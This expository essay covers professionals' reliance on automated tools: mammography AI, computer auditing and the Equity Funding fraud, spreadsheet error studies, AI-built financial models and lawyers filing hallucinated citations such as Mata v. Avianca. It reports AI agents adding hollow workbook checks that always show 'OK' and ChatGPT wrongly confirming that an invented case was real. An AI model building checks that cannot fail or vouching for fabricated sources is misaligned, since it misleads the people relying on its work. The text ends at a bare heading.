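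One feature of the German program worked much like ImageChecker. If a radiologist judged an examination normal and the program rated it highly suspicious, an alert asked the radiologist to look again. This happened 3,959 times in 260,739 examinations and led to 204 diagnoses of cancer. A second radiologist might have caught some of these anyway, since German screening also uses two readers. But about one alert in 19 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one mark in 2,000 in the calculation above. A radiologist who gets 15 alerts per 1,000 examinations also has time to consider each one carefully.

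The program labeled other examinations as normal, which carries the opposite risk that radiologists will only glance at them. Radiologists still sent 8,032 of these examinations for further discussion, and 20 of the women turned out to have cancer. The study can't show how many cancers radiologists missed because of the label.

The European results do not show how the same AI programs would perform in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. American radiologists call back around 10% of women, compared with about 2% in the Swedish trial. An American clinic could use AI to help its only reader find more cancers, but it usually has no second reader whose work AI could reduce.

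## Auditors, computer records and the Equity Funding fraud

The first computers auditors dealt with belonged to the companies they were checking, whereas radiologists and lawyers mostly used software that they or their employers had chosen. In the 1960s, more and more companies moved their accounts from paper ledgers to magnetic tape, which nobody can read without a computer. An auditor could ask the company's staff for a printout or find a way to examine the tapes and programs directly.

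### Around the computer and through it

Many auditors checked a computer's results without examining how it produced them. For a payroll, they took some of the time cards that had gone into the computer, worked out the wages by hand and compared their answers with the printed payroll. Mair (1971), in *New techniques in computer program verification*, an article for the accounting firm Touche Ross, calls this "auditing around the computer" because it treats the machine as a "black box". He thought it was cheap and often effective.

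Sampling can miss a fault that affects few records. Mair's example is a programmer at a savings institution who rounded every depositor's interest down to the penny and paid the leftover fractions into his own account. The auditors who sampled the accounts were not looking for fractions of a penny and never happened to test the programmer's. If there had been 100,000 accounts, a random sample of 200 would have had a 0.2% chance of including his.

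Auditing through the computer means testing the programs and the data files themselves. An auditor could read the program's code, but few knew enough about programming. Auditors could also feed the program a "test deck" of invented transactions with known answers, but test decks covered only the situations their designers had thought of. At one bank, a test deck confirmed that a loan program gave all the warnings it was supposed to. Nobody had planned a warning for negative balances, and a separate check found several such balances, one of them for $30,000. Mair preferred to process the client's data with a second, independent program and compare the results.

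Mair also warned that managers and auditors saw how rarely the equipment failed and assumed that the data must be reliable too. Petruzzelli (1966), a consultant at the accounting firm Haskins & Sells, had made the same point in a talk called *Auditing and EDP*, where he said that computers produce right and wrong information "at the same rate". (EDP, for electronic data processing, was the usual name for business computing.) One of his firm's clients had a billing program that seemed to run well, but the firm found that its table of sales taxes stopped at 3%, so every invoice in a state with a higher rate had charged too little tax. At another client, the sum of customers' balances differed from the ledger total by a quarter of a million dollars.

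At first, Haskins & Sells had to write separate audit programs for each client. Later in the decade it developed Auditape, a set of ready-made routines for selecting and analyzing records. According to *Generalized computer audit programs*, people with no special knowledge of computers could use it. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, first used Auditape in 1969, on federal housing records (*From Auditape to Computer Assisted Audit Techniques*, GAO, 1976). Other large firms built similar systems, and Mair wrote that auditors could learn the Touche Ross version, STRATA, in a week. So auditors could read a client's tapes themselves several years before the Equity Funding fraud was exposed.

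### False loans and false policies

Equity Funding Corporation of America, based in Los Angeles, sold mutual funds and life insurance as a package. A customer might buy $1,000 of fund shares, borrow $400 against them and use the loan to pay a year's insurance premium. The customer hoped the shares would grow by more than the interest on the loan. The company went public in 1964, and by 1969 its stock had reached $80 a share.

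Much of the profit behind that price was invented. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975) describes two separate schemes. In one, which began around 1964, employees invented loans to customers by raising the ledger totals for the amount customers owed and the commissions the company had earned. Grosman, the Touche Ross partner who audited the company after its collapse, wrote in *How to audit a known fraud* (1976) that until at least 1969 this took one entry a month or a quarter, and no computer. By the end of 1972, $61 million of the loans, or 61% of the total, did not exist.

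In 1969 or 1970 the company's life insurance subsidiary also began to invent policies and sell them to other insurers. Selling genuine policies this way is a normal practice called reinsurance. The other insurer pays cash at the start and receives most of the customer's later premiums. An invented policy with a premium of $100 brought in about $80 in its first year. After that, the subsidiary owed the other insurer about $90 a year, although no customer was paying the premiums.

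New false policies needed each year for every old one = 90 ÷ 80 = 1.125

If the company had had no other source of cash, the number of false policies would have more than doubled every year. The actual growth was slower, probably because the company also borrowed money and recorded some of its invented customers as having died or canceled. Even so, false insurance grew from $1.3 billion at the end of 1971 to $2.1 billion a year later, out of the $3.2 billion total that the subsidiary reported.

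Policies needed far more supporting detail than a ledger total, which made the computer useful. Employees used it to rewrite the subsidiary's journals for 1972, spreading the false entries over the whole year instead of leaving them bunched together. Flory and Cooper (1976), in *Equity Funding*, report that secret codes marked the false policies so that special programs could leave them out of selected printouts. Other employees, in a small office a couple of miles from headquarters, made up applications and health records for the false policies.

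### What the auditors accepted

For the 1972 audit, the accounting firm Seidman & Seidman needed a list of the individual loans that made up the total in the ledger. *Those daring young con men of equity funding* (Robertson, 1973), a *Fortune* article, reports that Equity Funding had about 20,000 genuine customers for its package and claimed 50,000. Its staff had the computer print the genuine loans over and over until they added up to the ledger total. The list left out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number. Only 1,000 three-digit endings are possible, so each would have appeared about 20 times even on a list of 20,000 genuine loans, and repeated numbers were no cause for suspicion.

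The auditors chose 2,000 loans from the list and prepared letters asking the borrowers to confirm them. Someone at the company ran the sample through the computer, found the duplicates and substituted other names and addresses, including those of friends who would confirm the loans.

The company's own computer file would have exposed the fraud. When Grosman's team arrived in April 1973, the ledger showed about $108 million in loans, but the detailed file added up to only $43 million. That $43 million was genuine, because nobody had put the false loans into the file. An auditor who had totaled it with Auditape or STRATA would have found $65 million missing. The conspirators might have supplied a doctored tape instead, but they would have had to prepare one. An auditor with no computer could have insisted on a list with names and full loan numbers.

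The subsidiary also claimed to own $24 million in bonds, which a Chicago bank was supposedly holding. The conspirators rented an office nearby under a name very close to the bank's and gave the auditors its address. An Equity Funding officer went to Chicago to intercept the auditors' letter. When it didn't come, the conspirators feared that the post office had delivered it to the real bank, but the auditors had forgotten to mail it. It arrived later, and the officer apparently signed and returned it.

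Another accounting firm, Peat, Marwick, Mitchell, came close to discovering the false policies. It was checking policies for a company that owned one of the reinsurers, and early in 1971 it found problems, such as missing files, with more than 20% of its sample. It then sent 66 letters to the salesmen who had supposedly sold the doubtful policies, and 49 came back with confirmations. When the accountants returned later that year, officials said they were too busy to help, and the accountants left and did not return.

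No auditor wrote to policyholders until rumors of fraud had begun to spread. Fred Levin, the executive in charge of insurance, had forbidden it on the grounds that it would "upset the salesmen". Nor was it a standard test, because an insurance policy is a promise to pay, and auditors did not expect a company to exaggerate what it owed. Reinsurance gave Equity Funding a reason to do so, since each extra policy brought in cash and raised reported profits.

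### How the fraud came out

In February 1973 the company fired an executive named Ronald Secrist. On March 7 he told his story to the New York State Insurance Department and to Raymond Dirks, who analyzed insurance stocks for a brokerage firm. Dirks investigated and took his findings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. On March 30, state examiners from Illinois visited the bank in Chicago and learned that it had never held the bonds.

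By then the auditors were telephoning policyholders. They reached 35 people from some suspicious groups of policies, and only six confirmed that they had the insurance the records showed. The company filed for bankruptcy protection on April 5. In May 1975 a federal jury convicted three of the accountants involved.

A clue to the fraud had been in print for years. Equity Funding claimed to have sold $226.3 million of life insurance in 1966, most of it issued by Pennsylvania Life, but Pennsylvania Life's prospectus put Equity Funding's sales of its policies at $58.6 million. Robertson found no sign that any auditor or regulator had noticed the difference before *Barron's* reported it in April 1973.

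### Was it a computer crime?

Much of the press coverage described a "computer fraud". The institute's committee preferred "computer-assisted fraud", because employees had made the main false entries by hand and used the computer mostly for concealment. It concluded that "a knowledge of computer audit techniques was not essential to the detection" of the fraud, and that customary manual procedures would have given reasonable assurance of finding it. For example, auditors could have compared the commissions the company recorded as income with those it paid to its salesmen, or inspected the bonds. Grosman had at first expected a sophisticated computer crime, but came to call it an "ordinary securities fraud".

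The committee had reason to prefer this conclusion, which spared the profession new rules. It also worked with hindsight and did not examine what the auditors had done. However, the conclusion was unflattering to the auditors. Two of the committee's five members opposed publishing the report while lawsuits continued, partly because readers might infer that the audits had been deficient.

The committee conceded, however, that customary checks might not have exposed some of the false assets, including $21.8 million supposedly due from two foreign companies that Equity Funding secretly controlled. It suggested that auditors should sometimes write to policyholders, which they had not customarily done. It also noted that an auditor who used the client's own programs to list the loans would have to test those programs, and would need technical training to do so.

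The evidence mostly supports the committee. The fraud began without a computer, and a few telephone calls were enough to confirm the rumors about the policies. But the computer made it easier to fabricate detailed records, which by the committee's own account would have taken an enormous amount of clerical work to produce by hand. Nobody recorded whether the auditors trusted the list of loans more because a computer had printed it, but they accepted it even though they had not produced it, could not trace it back to the file and could not fully read it.

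Other computer crimes of the period were similar. EDP Analyzer's *The Importance of EDP Audit and Control* (1977) describes a government review of 69 cases in federal agencies, with total losses of over $2.1 million. In at least 50 of them, the culprits were people who used the systems, not computer staff, and the most common method was to enter false transactions. Honest mistakes could cost more than crimes, and one Army program wasted an estimated $900,000 a year because it often shipped supplies from the wrong depot.

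### Slow changes in standards and training

Flory and Cooper surveyed 500 accounting firms and practitioners in November 1973, eight months after the scandal broke. Only 105 gave usable answers. Of these, 3% had formally changed how they audited computerized accounts, 42% had exchanged informal suggestions, and 7% had not heard of the case.

In December 1974 the accountants' institute issued an auditing standard on how computer processing affects an auditor's study of a company's internal controls. These controls are routines, such as having different people enter and approve payments, meant to prevent or catch errors. The special committee reported two months later and proposed no further standards for computer records.

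Specialists had begun to organize before the scandal. ISACA, first called the EDP Auditors Association, dates from the 1960s, according to its *Computer Technology and Auditing*. But in 1977 *EDP Analyzer* reported that internal auditors, who work for the company they check, still tended to audit around the computer. Its report covered a large study by the Institute of Internal Auditors, for which IBM had provided $500,000. In 1982, *A Practical Guide to EDP Auditing* said that experienced computer auditors were scarce and that few colleges taught the subject in any depth.

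### Automated tools and AI in audits

Auditors now routinely use software to analyze every entry in a company's ledger, whereas earlier auditors tested a sample. Some of this software uses AI to pick out entries that look unusual. In 2024 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, asked the country's six largest accounting firms how they approved and monitored their automated tools.

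The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that all six firms tested whether a tool worked as intended before releasing it. None formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. Firms that tracked their tools mainly counted how many teams used them, typically for licensing. Only two firms listed a tool's limitations on its approval form, although others said they covered limitations in training. Audit teams also wrote routines for individual clients and usually checked these themselves, much as accountants check their own spreadsheets.

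The firms gave these answers in 2024, when they were already working on better monitoring. KPMG's UK firm said that it tracked the adoption of its tools carefully but that quantifying their effect was a "subjective matter", according to a press report reposted by caalley, a website for Indian accountants. Although audit quality is hard to reduce to one number, a firm could plant false entries in copies of old ledgers and count how many its teams found with and without a tool. It could also have people check a random sample of the entries that the tool had passed as normal. The history of mammography software suggests that testing a tool before its release cannot replace such checks.

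The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), guidance published alongside the review, uses an invented audit to show how such a tool can mislead. The program flags some ledger entries because their amounts are unusual for entries with the same description. The auditors find that these amounts are correct, which makes them suspicious of similar entries that the program did not flag. Those entries record genuine transactions but have the wrong descriptions. The auditors discover this only because they ask why the program flagged the entries it did.

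The firm in the example also keeps its older, rule-based checks, because a program that looks for unusual items can miss improper ones that are common. About two-thirds of the insurance on the books of Equity Funding's subsidiary was false by the end of 1972, so a search for unusual policies might have flagged the real ones. The large ledger entries for loans, which had almost no paperwork behind them, would have been easier to flag.

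In 2024, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) amended its standards on technology-assisted analysis. Among other things, auditors must evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company received from outsiders and passed on to the auditors, such as copies of a bank's records. A broader PCAOB standard on firms' quality control takes effect on December 15, 2026 (Hagy (2026), *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*). However, the board's chair, Jim Logothetis, outlined plans in June to revamp it (Cohn (2026), *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). Logothetis expects AI to strengthen accounting but thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood (2026), *PCAOB's Logothetis*).

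British regulators also hold a human auditor responsible for the result even when AI summarizes board minutes or reviews contracts, according to *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies*, from ICAS, the Scottish accountants' institute. In November 2026 the FRC issued new guidance that allows auditors to use AI but warns that sharing AI-derived insights with the audited company can threaten their independence, as Wraight (2026) reported in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*. The regulator also told firms not to exaggerate their use of AI to sell clients additional services, according to Hodge (2026) in *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*.

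## Spreadsheets and the confidence of the people who build them

Equity Funding's own staff ran the computer that helped to conceal its fraud. A few years after the company collapsed, accountants began writing their own calculations on small computers, without a programmer, using VisiCalc, the first modern spreadsheet program. According to Levy's *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge* (1984), Dan Bricklin thought of it in a classroom at Harvard Business School in the spring of 1978. He wrote it for the Apple II with his friend Bob Frankston, and it went on sale on October 17, 1979. The BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* reports that within a few years many accountants divided their careers into the time before VisiCalc and the time after.

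### Why accountants took to it so fast

Before VisiCalc, accountants planned on paper ledger sheets, which Simply Statistics' *Spreadsheets* (2016) describes as tedious to make and keep up to date. If an interest rate changed, someone had to rework every figure that depended on it. VisiCalc kept the rows and columns but let a cell hold a formula, so those figures updated automatically. It did in seconds what had taken a person a day, according to Alabama Public Radio (2015). Clients began asking what would happen if they hired more people or charged a little less. Many bookkeepers and clerks lost their work to the software, but the number of jobs for accountants grew.

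The program was also easy to learn. *The spreadsheet interface* argues that users had to master only two concepts, cells and functions. Ronen, Palley and Lucas add in *Spreadsheet Analysis and Design* (1987) that people used spreadsheets to avoid the long delays of traditional computing. An accountant who no longer waited for a programmer also lost whatever testing the programmer would have done.

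A spreadsheet almost never makes an arithmetic mistake, but its formulas can cover the wrong cells. In an invented example, an accountant lists twelve costs in rows 2 to 13 of column B and totals them elsewhere with the formula SUM(B2:B13). A colleague later types a thirteenth cost, $40,000 for insurance, into row 14. The total does not change, because the formula stops at row 13, and nothing on the screen looks unfinished. Someone adding up the column with a pocket calculator would probably have included the insurance. *Bringing Design to Software* points out that a spreadsheet's intermediate calculations are invisible unless the user chooses to look at them.

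A tidy layout can add to overconfidence. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2003) describes an experiment in which Brian Reithel and colleagues showed people four spreadsheets, short or long and well or badly formatted. People had much more confidence in the long, well-formatted one than in the other three, although a long spreadsheet has more places for an error.

### Nine experienced users

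Brown and Gould (1987), in *An Experimental Study of People Creating Spreadsheets*, had nine experienced users build three spreadsheets each from written descriptions. Of the 27 spreadsheets, 17 (63%) contained errors, and every user made at least one. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, count 15 errors in the experiment that led to wrong numbers, of which 11 were in formulas and only three were typing mistakes.

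When Brown and Gould asked the users how sure they were of their work, the average answer was "quite confident", or four on a five-point scale. Panko notes that this may mean only moderate confidence. He later found a more precise way to measure confidence.

Other experiments gave similar results. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) combined studies in which about a thousand people built spreadsheets from written problems. Most of the spreadsheets had only 25 to 50 cells, and 51% of them all had errors. Experience helped less than one might hope. On one simple task, 35% of undergraduates' spreadsheets had errors, compared with 24% for business students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet work. The experienced group had only 17 people, and the difference was not statistically significant.

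Spreadsheets built for laboratory experiments are small, and nobody will use them to make a decision. People who build one for their own company may take more care, and they or their colleagues may notice errors during months of use. But a company's spreadsheets are often much larger.

### Inspecting 88 working spreadsheets

Panko's *Two Experiments in Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* combined seven inspections of spreadsheets that organizations had built for real work. Of the 88 spreadsheets, 94% contained errors, though the inspectors did not all count the same things.

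| Inspectors | Spreadsheets | With errors | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coopers & Lybrand, accountants | 23 | 91% | Results wrong by at least 5% |
| KPMG, accountants | 22 | 91% | Major errors |
| Lawrence and Lee, consultants | 30 | 100% | Points queried in a first version |
| Butler, British tax authority | 7 | 86% | Errors that increased the tax due |
| Clermont and colleagues | 3 | 100% | Wrong numbers and risky practices |
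| Hicks; Lukasik | 3 | 100% | Errors in individual cells |

Powell and colleagues doubt that these figures give a reliable estimate. Lawrence and Lee reported how many formulas an auditor wanted to discuss with the developer, and the developers then revised their models an average of six times. In Clermont's three workbooks, only 241 of 1,832 faulty cells had errors that affected the numbers.

Without Lawrence and Lee's 30 spreadsheets, the share of spreadsheets with errors is still 91% (53 of 58), but the estimated share of *cells* with errors falls from 5.2% to about 1.3%. The choice of spreadsheets may also matter, because companies probably send consultants the large and risky ones. Older inspections found far fewer errors. In 1992, for example, British tax inspectors found errors that increased the tax due in only 11% of 273 spreadsheets, though Panko thinks most of the early methods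 missed many errors.

Stephen Powell and his colleagues at Dartmouth College then inspected 50 working spreadsheets themselves and found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on how they defined an error. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) objects that the team spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet and may have missed the kinds of error that software cannot find.

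### Which errors mattered

The Dartmouth team's next study is more useful to a manager because it measured the effect of each error. For *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008) collected 25 spreadsheets from volunteers at five organizations. Two researchers inspected each spreadsheet and asked the person who had built it about possible errors. Of the 381 possible errors, 117 were confirmed. The researchers corrected each one and recorded how much the result changed.

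Sixteen of the 25 spreadsheets had errors, but only 11 had an error that affected a number. Of the 117 corrections, 47 changed no results, often because a formula pointed to the wrong cell but that cell happened to contain the right number. Most of the others changed a result by less than 10%. A few had enormous effects, and the largest changed a figure by more than $110 million.

The builders were not especially surprised. Some said they knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but that it gave the right answer, or that nobody used that result any more. This was often sensible. But Powell and colleagues saw no sign that people took more care when more was at stake. One of the best spreadsheets scheduled doctors and nurses, and a mistake in it would have put someone on two shifts in a row. Some of the worst spreadsheets calculated a financial firm's taxes, which came to billions of dollars.

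Spreadsheets can also lead to costly mistakes when every formula is right, and checking the arithmetic won't catch them. In 2008 the British bank Barclays was buying assets from Lehman Brothers, which had just gone bankrupt. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a junior associate accidentally led Barclays to buy 179 additional assets because the spreadsheet was unclear.

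### How small error rates add up

Suppose that someone gets 99% of formulas right, and that an error in one formula makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has no errors is:

0.99 × 0.99 × ... (100 times) = 0.99^100 = about 37%

In a spreadsheet with about 100 different formulas, a person who gets 99% of formulas right will still produce a faulty spreadsheet nearly two times out of three. If 2% of formulas are wrong, the chance of an error-free spreadsheet falls to 13%. To have a 90% chance, the person could get only about one formula in 1,000 wrong. Copies of a formula don't count separately, since a correct formula copied down 100 rows is mostly one opportunity for error.

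People tend to underestimate how likely a spreadsheet is to contain an error. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) reports that many people think that if 5% of formulas are wrong, the whole spreadsheet has a 15% or 20% chance of an error. The chance is 40% even with only ten formulas.

Real errors, however, are not independent. The 25 Dartmouth spreadsheets averaged 4.7 errors each. If errors had fallen at random on spreadsheets of equal size, fewer than one spreadsheet in 100 would have had none. But nine of the 25 had none, including all five from a small consulting company with a demanding culture, while two spreadsheets from another organization had a total of 66. The calculation therefore exaggerates how hard it is for a careful firm to build a clean spreadsheet, and a company's average error rate is a poor guide to any one of its spreadsheets.

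### Warnings and feedback

Panko wanted to replace "quite confident" with a number, so he asked business students to build a two-year income forecast for a company selling slow cookers and then estimate the chance that they had made an error. The 35 students who worked alone estimated 18% on average, but 86% of them had made an error. Groups of three made errors in only 27% of their spreadsheets, but they had expected 13%. Afterwards Panko showed one class these results, and well over half of the students who had worked alone raised their hands when he asked who thought they were among the few with a correct answer.

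In a second experiment, 55 students each built two spreadsheets, an income forecast and a bid to build a wall. Before they started, 28 of them read a warning in bold type that 80% of earlier students had made errors on the forecast and 40% on the wall bid. The other 27 saw no warning.

The warning lowered the students' confidence. Those who read it put their chance of an error at 56% on average, compared with 37% for the others. It also seemed to improve their work. Seven of the 28 warned students (25%) got both spreadsheets right, compared with two of the other 27 (7%). That difference of five students is statistically significant only on a test that assumes in advance that a warning can't do harm.

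All the students became more confident as they worked. Their average estimate of the chance of an error fell from 49% before they built the spreadsheets to 38% afterwards. Panko suspects that people who catch a few of their own mistakes conclude that they are good at catching mistakes.

Telling students how often *other* people fail is weak feedback. Panko cites research on card players suggesting that people judge their own accuracy well only when they regularly get detailed feedback on their results and study it. Expert bridge players, who analyze each hand, are good judges of their own accuracy. Blackjack dealers see just as many hands but have no reason to analyze them, and they are no better judges of the game than anyone else.

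Better feedback did not solve the problem. In *Are We Overconfident in Our Understanding of Overconfidence?*, Panko reports that Justin Goo tested feedback in a 2002 dissertation and found that it reduced overconfidence somewhat but produced no statistically significant reduction in errors. By then Panko was calling the improvement in his own experiment "minimal".

### What inspection finds

A person who doubts a spreadsheet still has to find the errors. *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999) reports an experiment in which 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors, or about five of the eight. They then inspected it again in groups of three and found 83%.

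No group found an error that all its members had missed when working alone, and one group left out an error that a member had found. If each student had independently had a 63% chance of spotting each error, three students together would have found 95% of them. They found fewer because some errors were hard for everyone to spot. A second reader who works separately is therefore valuable, but a third will tend to miss the same errors as the first two.

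The errors that inspectors miss are often the serious ones. Panko estimates that inspectors catch 85% to 99% of typing and pointing slips, 40% to 60% of wrong formulas, and almost no errors in the model's design, such as a cost the builder never thought of. These figures are rough and come from several kinds of study, but an inspector who sees only the finished spreadsheet has little chance of noticing a missing cost.

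Many people check a spreadsheet only by glancing at the results to see if they look reasonable. Panko compares this to treating a cold with whiskey, which is popular but doesn't work. A glance is quick and may catch a total that is ten times too large, but it won't catch one that is 4% too small.

### Why so few organizations inspect

In interviews that Powell and colleagues describe, 25 of 44 managers agreed that spreadsheet errors were "a significant threat to decisions". Yet surveys through the 1990s found that few companies required tests and that most controls were informal. At the five organizations Dartmouth studied, most of the people who built spreadsheets did no testing as such. They most often cited lack of time as the reason they didn't build better ones.

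Proper inspection takes a lot of work. Software companies spend about a third of their effort on testing. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) cites a count of 65,806 spreadsheets on the servers of just two organizations. Even at 3.25 hours each, which critics thought too short, one person would need more than 100 years to inspect them all. Since many errors have no effect, a company would be foolish to try. It would do better to choose the few dozen spreadsheets on which large sums depend, but the Dartmouth study suggests that companies did not reliably do that either.

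Individuals have even less reason to inspect their spreadsheets. An employee who skips testing finishes sooner, and any error may never come to light, or may surface years later in someone else's department. Panko adds that the research doesn't feel true to people, because they remember the errors they fixed and don't know about the ones they missed.

Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers of American public companies have had to assess their controls over financial reporting, which can include important spreadsheets. But the act does not require anyone to inspect a spreadsheet cell by cell, and auditing standards mainly bind the auditor, not the employee who builds a forecast. More than a decade after the act, Panko wrote that few companies had responded to the research with serious testing. Most of the surveys he relied on date from before the act, so it is unclear how much the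 act changed.

Professional guidance deals mostly with how to build a spreadsheet. The accountants' institute ICAEW published a financial modelling code in 2018, and such codes largely agree on principles like stating units and keeping assumptions in one place. This advice makes a spreadsheet easier to read, but the evidence that it prevents errors is mixed. In one experiment, students who received advice on planning, simpler formulas or testing averaged between 4.2 and 4.6 errors, compared with 6.4 for those who received none. In an unpublished comparison, Panko found almost no difference in errors between spreadsheets with and without a separate section for assumptions.

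### Spreadsheets built and checked by AI

AI could make inspection cheap enough to do routinely. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) gave eight models 100 financial workbooks with planted errors, without saying where the errors were or what kind to look for. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, corrected about half of the cells that needed changing. It fully repaired only 12 of the 100 workbooks, which averaged 21 sheets each. A workbook counted as repaired only if every cell was right. Developers have released much stronger models since.

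*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested newer models on a different job, answering questions about complete workbooks and data files. Professionals wrote the 70 questions, such as which tenants' rents would change in the next three years. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, fully answering 38.3% of them. In one case, another model missed three tenancies listed on a separate sheet, one of them in a row hidden by a filter. The professionals based the questions on work that AI had already failed at, so the score understates how well models do on ordinary questions.

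Poeltl and colleagues asked AI agents to build 101 financial models from scratch, the longest of which would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours. On tasks of medium difficulty and above, the best agent got all the numbers right 59% of the time. Only 16% of the best-ranked agent's workbooks were both correct and of professional quality. The researchers didn't test people on the same tasks, so the results don't show that accountants would do better. Half of the much smaller spreadsheets in the laboratory studies had errors too.

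Many agents added checks to their workbooks, as a careful accountant would, but some of these were worthless. In one workbook, a summary cell displayed "OK" unless another cell contained "FAIL". When the check in that other cell broke, it showed an error code instead, so the summary still displayed "OK". Dozens of workbooks had similar faults. Other checks compared a forecast with the same past figures the agent had used to calculate it, so the forecast was bound to pass.

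The strongest agents rarely wrote a formula that didn't do what they intended. Among the Claude and GPT agents, 85% of the wrong workbooks came from misreading the instructions or from poor professional judgment, such as paying a full monthly salary every two weeks. Human inspectors are worst at finding errors like these in a finished spreadsheet. Checking each formula may only confirm that it does what the agent intended, so an accountant who checks an AI-built model needs to start from the original request and work out some of the answers independently.

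## Lawyers and generative AI since 2023

Since early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, lawyers have been citing court decisions that don't exist, even though they can usually check this in a minute. An accountant, by comparison, may need hours to find a missing cost in a spreadsheet.

Such tools have spread much faster than the early legal databases did. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students who work at firms over the summer) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Some law schools, including Berkeley's, bar AI for most coursework, so some students may first use it regularly on a client's case.

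### How a language model invents a case

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, based on patterns in the text it learned from. American legal citations follow a strict pattern, which makes them easy to imitate. A famous invented example is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). The numbers place the opinion at page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series, and the parentheses give the appeals court and the year. The airline, the court and the volume are real, but the lawsuit never existed, and the citation belongs to an unrelated decision by another court.

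A model can usually get a famous case right because the case's name and date appear together in many documents. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hallucination-Free?* that the training text may contain little or nothing about an obscure case, so the model may produce a realistic date that is wrong. Asking for a case to support an argument that no court has accepted is probably riskier still. The model should answer that no such case exists, but the usual response to a request for a case is a citation. Computer scientists call these errors hallucinations.

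### *Mata v. Avianca*

In February 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, hoped to show that the airline's bankruptcy had extended the deadline. But he had always practiced in state courts and did not know this area of federal law.

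Schwartz turned to ChatGPT after the legal database Fastcase proved unhelpful, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. He asked it to argue that a bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing, then to supply supporting cases, and it did. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief because Schwartz could not practice in that federal court. Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) reports that LoDuca read the brief for grammar and flow but looked up none of the cases. He trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years.

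Schwartz looked for the full text of *Varghese* and could not find it. He told the court he had thought the decision might be unpublished or hard to get, and added, "I just never thought it could be made up." He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it answered yes. His mistake is easier to understand because, for fifty years, lawyers had used databases that had gaps but did not make up cases, so a lawyer who could not find a cited case could reasonably suspect a gap.

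On March 15, 2023, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases. Judge Castel could not find several of them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. A careful reader would have suspected *Varghese*, because it starts as a claim over one man's death, turns into a complaint by another man whose flight was overbooked, and stops without a conclusion.

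Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper. But under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, lawyers who sign a filing vouch that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. He found that LoDuca and Schwartz had both acted in bad faith by consciously avoiding the truth and misleading the court. LoDuca, for example, had obtained extra time by saying he was on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away. Castel added that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted the problem in March or April instead of late May.

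The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge to whom ChatGPT had attributed an invented opinion, according to Justia's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023). Even the lawyers who defended Schwartz and the firm listed three of the invented cases among the authorities in their own brief, though they caught the mistake themselves.

### More than 2,000 decisions

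In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting court decisions about material that AI had made up. He had found 2,334 by late November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Hicks writes that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a smaller collection for the UK, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) attributes 64% of them to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers or their firms, with the rest mixed or unclear.

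People without lawyers may be more exposed to invented law because of how they ask for help. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that they tend to describe their problems in everyday language and start from popular misconceptions, which a model may build on. For example, a tenant might ask for cases showing that a landlord can never enter a rented home. A lawyer would probably see that the premise is wrong, but the tenant has no reason to doubt an answer that supports it.

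Charlotin's count can't show how often AI leads to a false filing, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. Suppose people file 10,000 AI-assisted documents one year, 100 of them with invented cases, and 30,000 the next, 150 of them with invented cases. The count rises by half, while the error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%.

Lee warns that his collection includes suspected and disputed uses of AI as well as confirmed ones. The counts also leave out many real cases. Lee has said the known ones may be only the "tip of the iceberg", since many lower courts don't publish their decisions. A court may also fail to notice an invented case, particularly if neither side has a lawyer to look it up.

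The number of new cases has started to fall. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The latest figures may still rise as he learns of more decisions. He mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. He does not think the total is large, all things considered, though about 60% of the cases he has found date from 2026.

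### A false citation in a decision to prosecute a child

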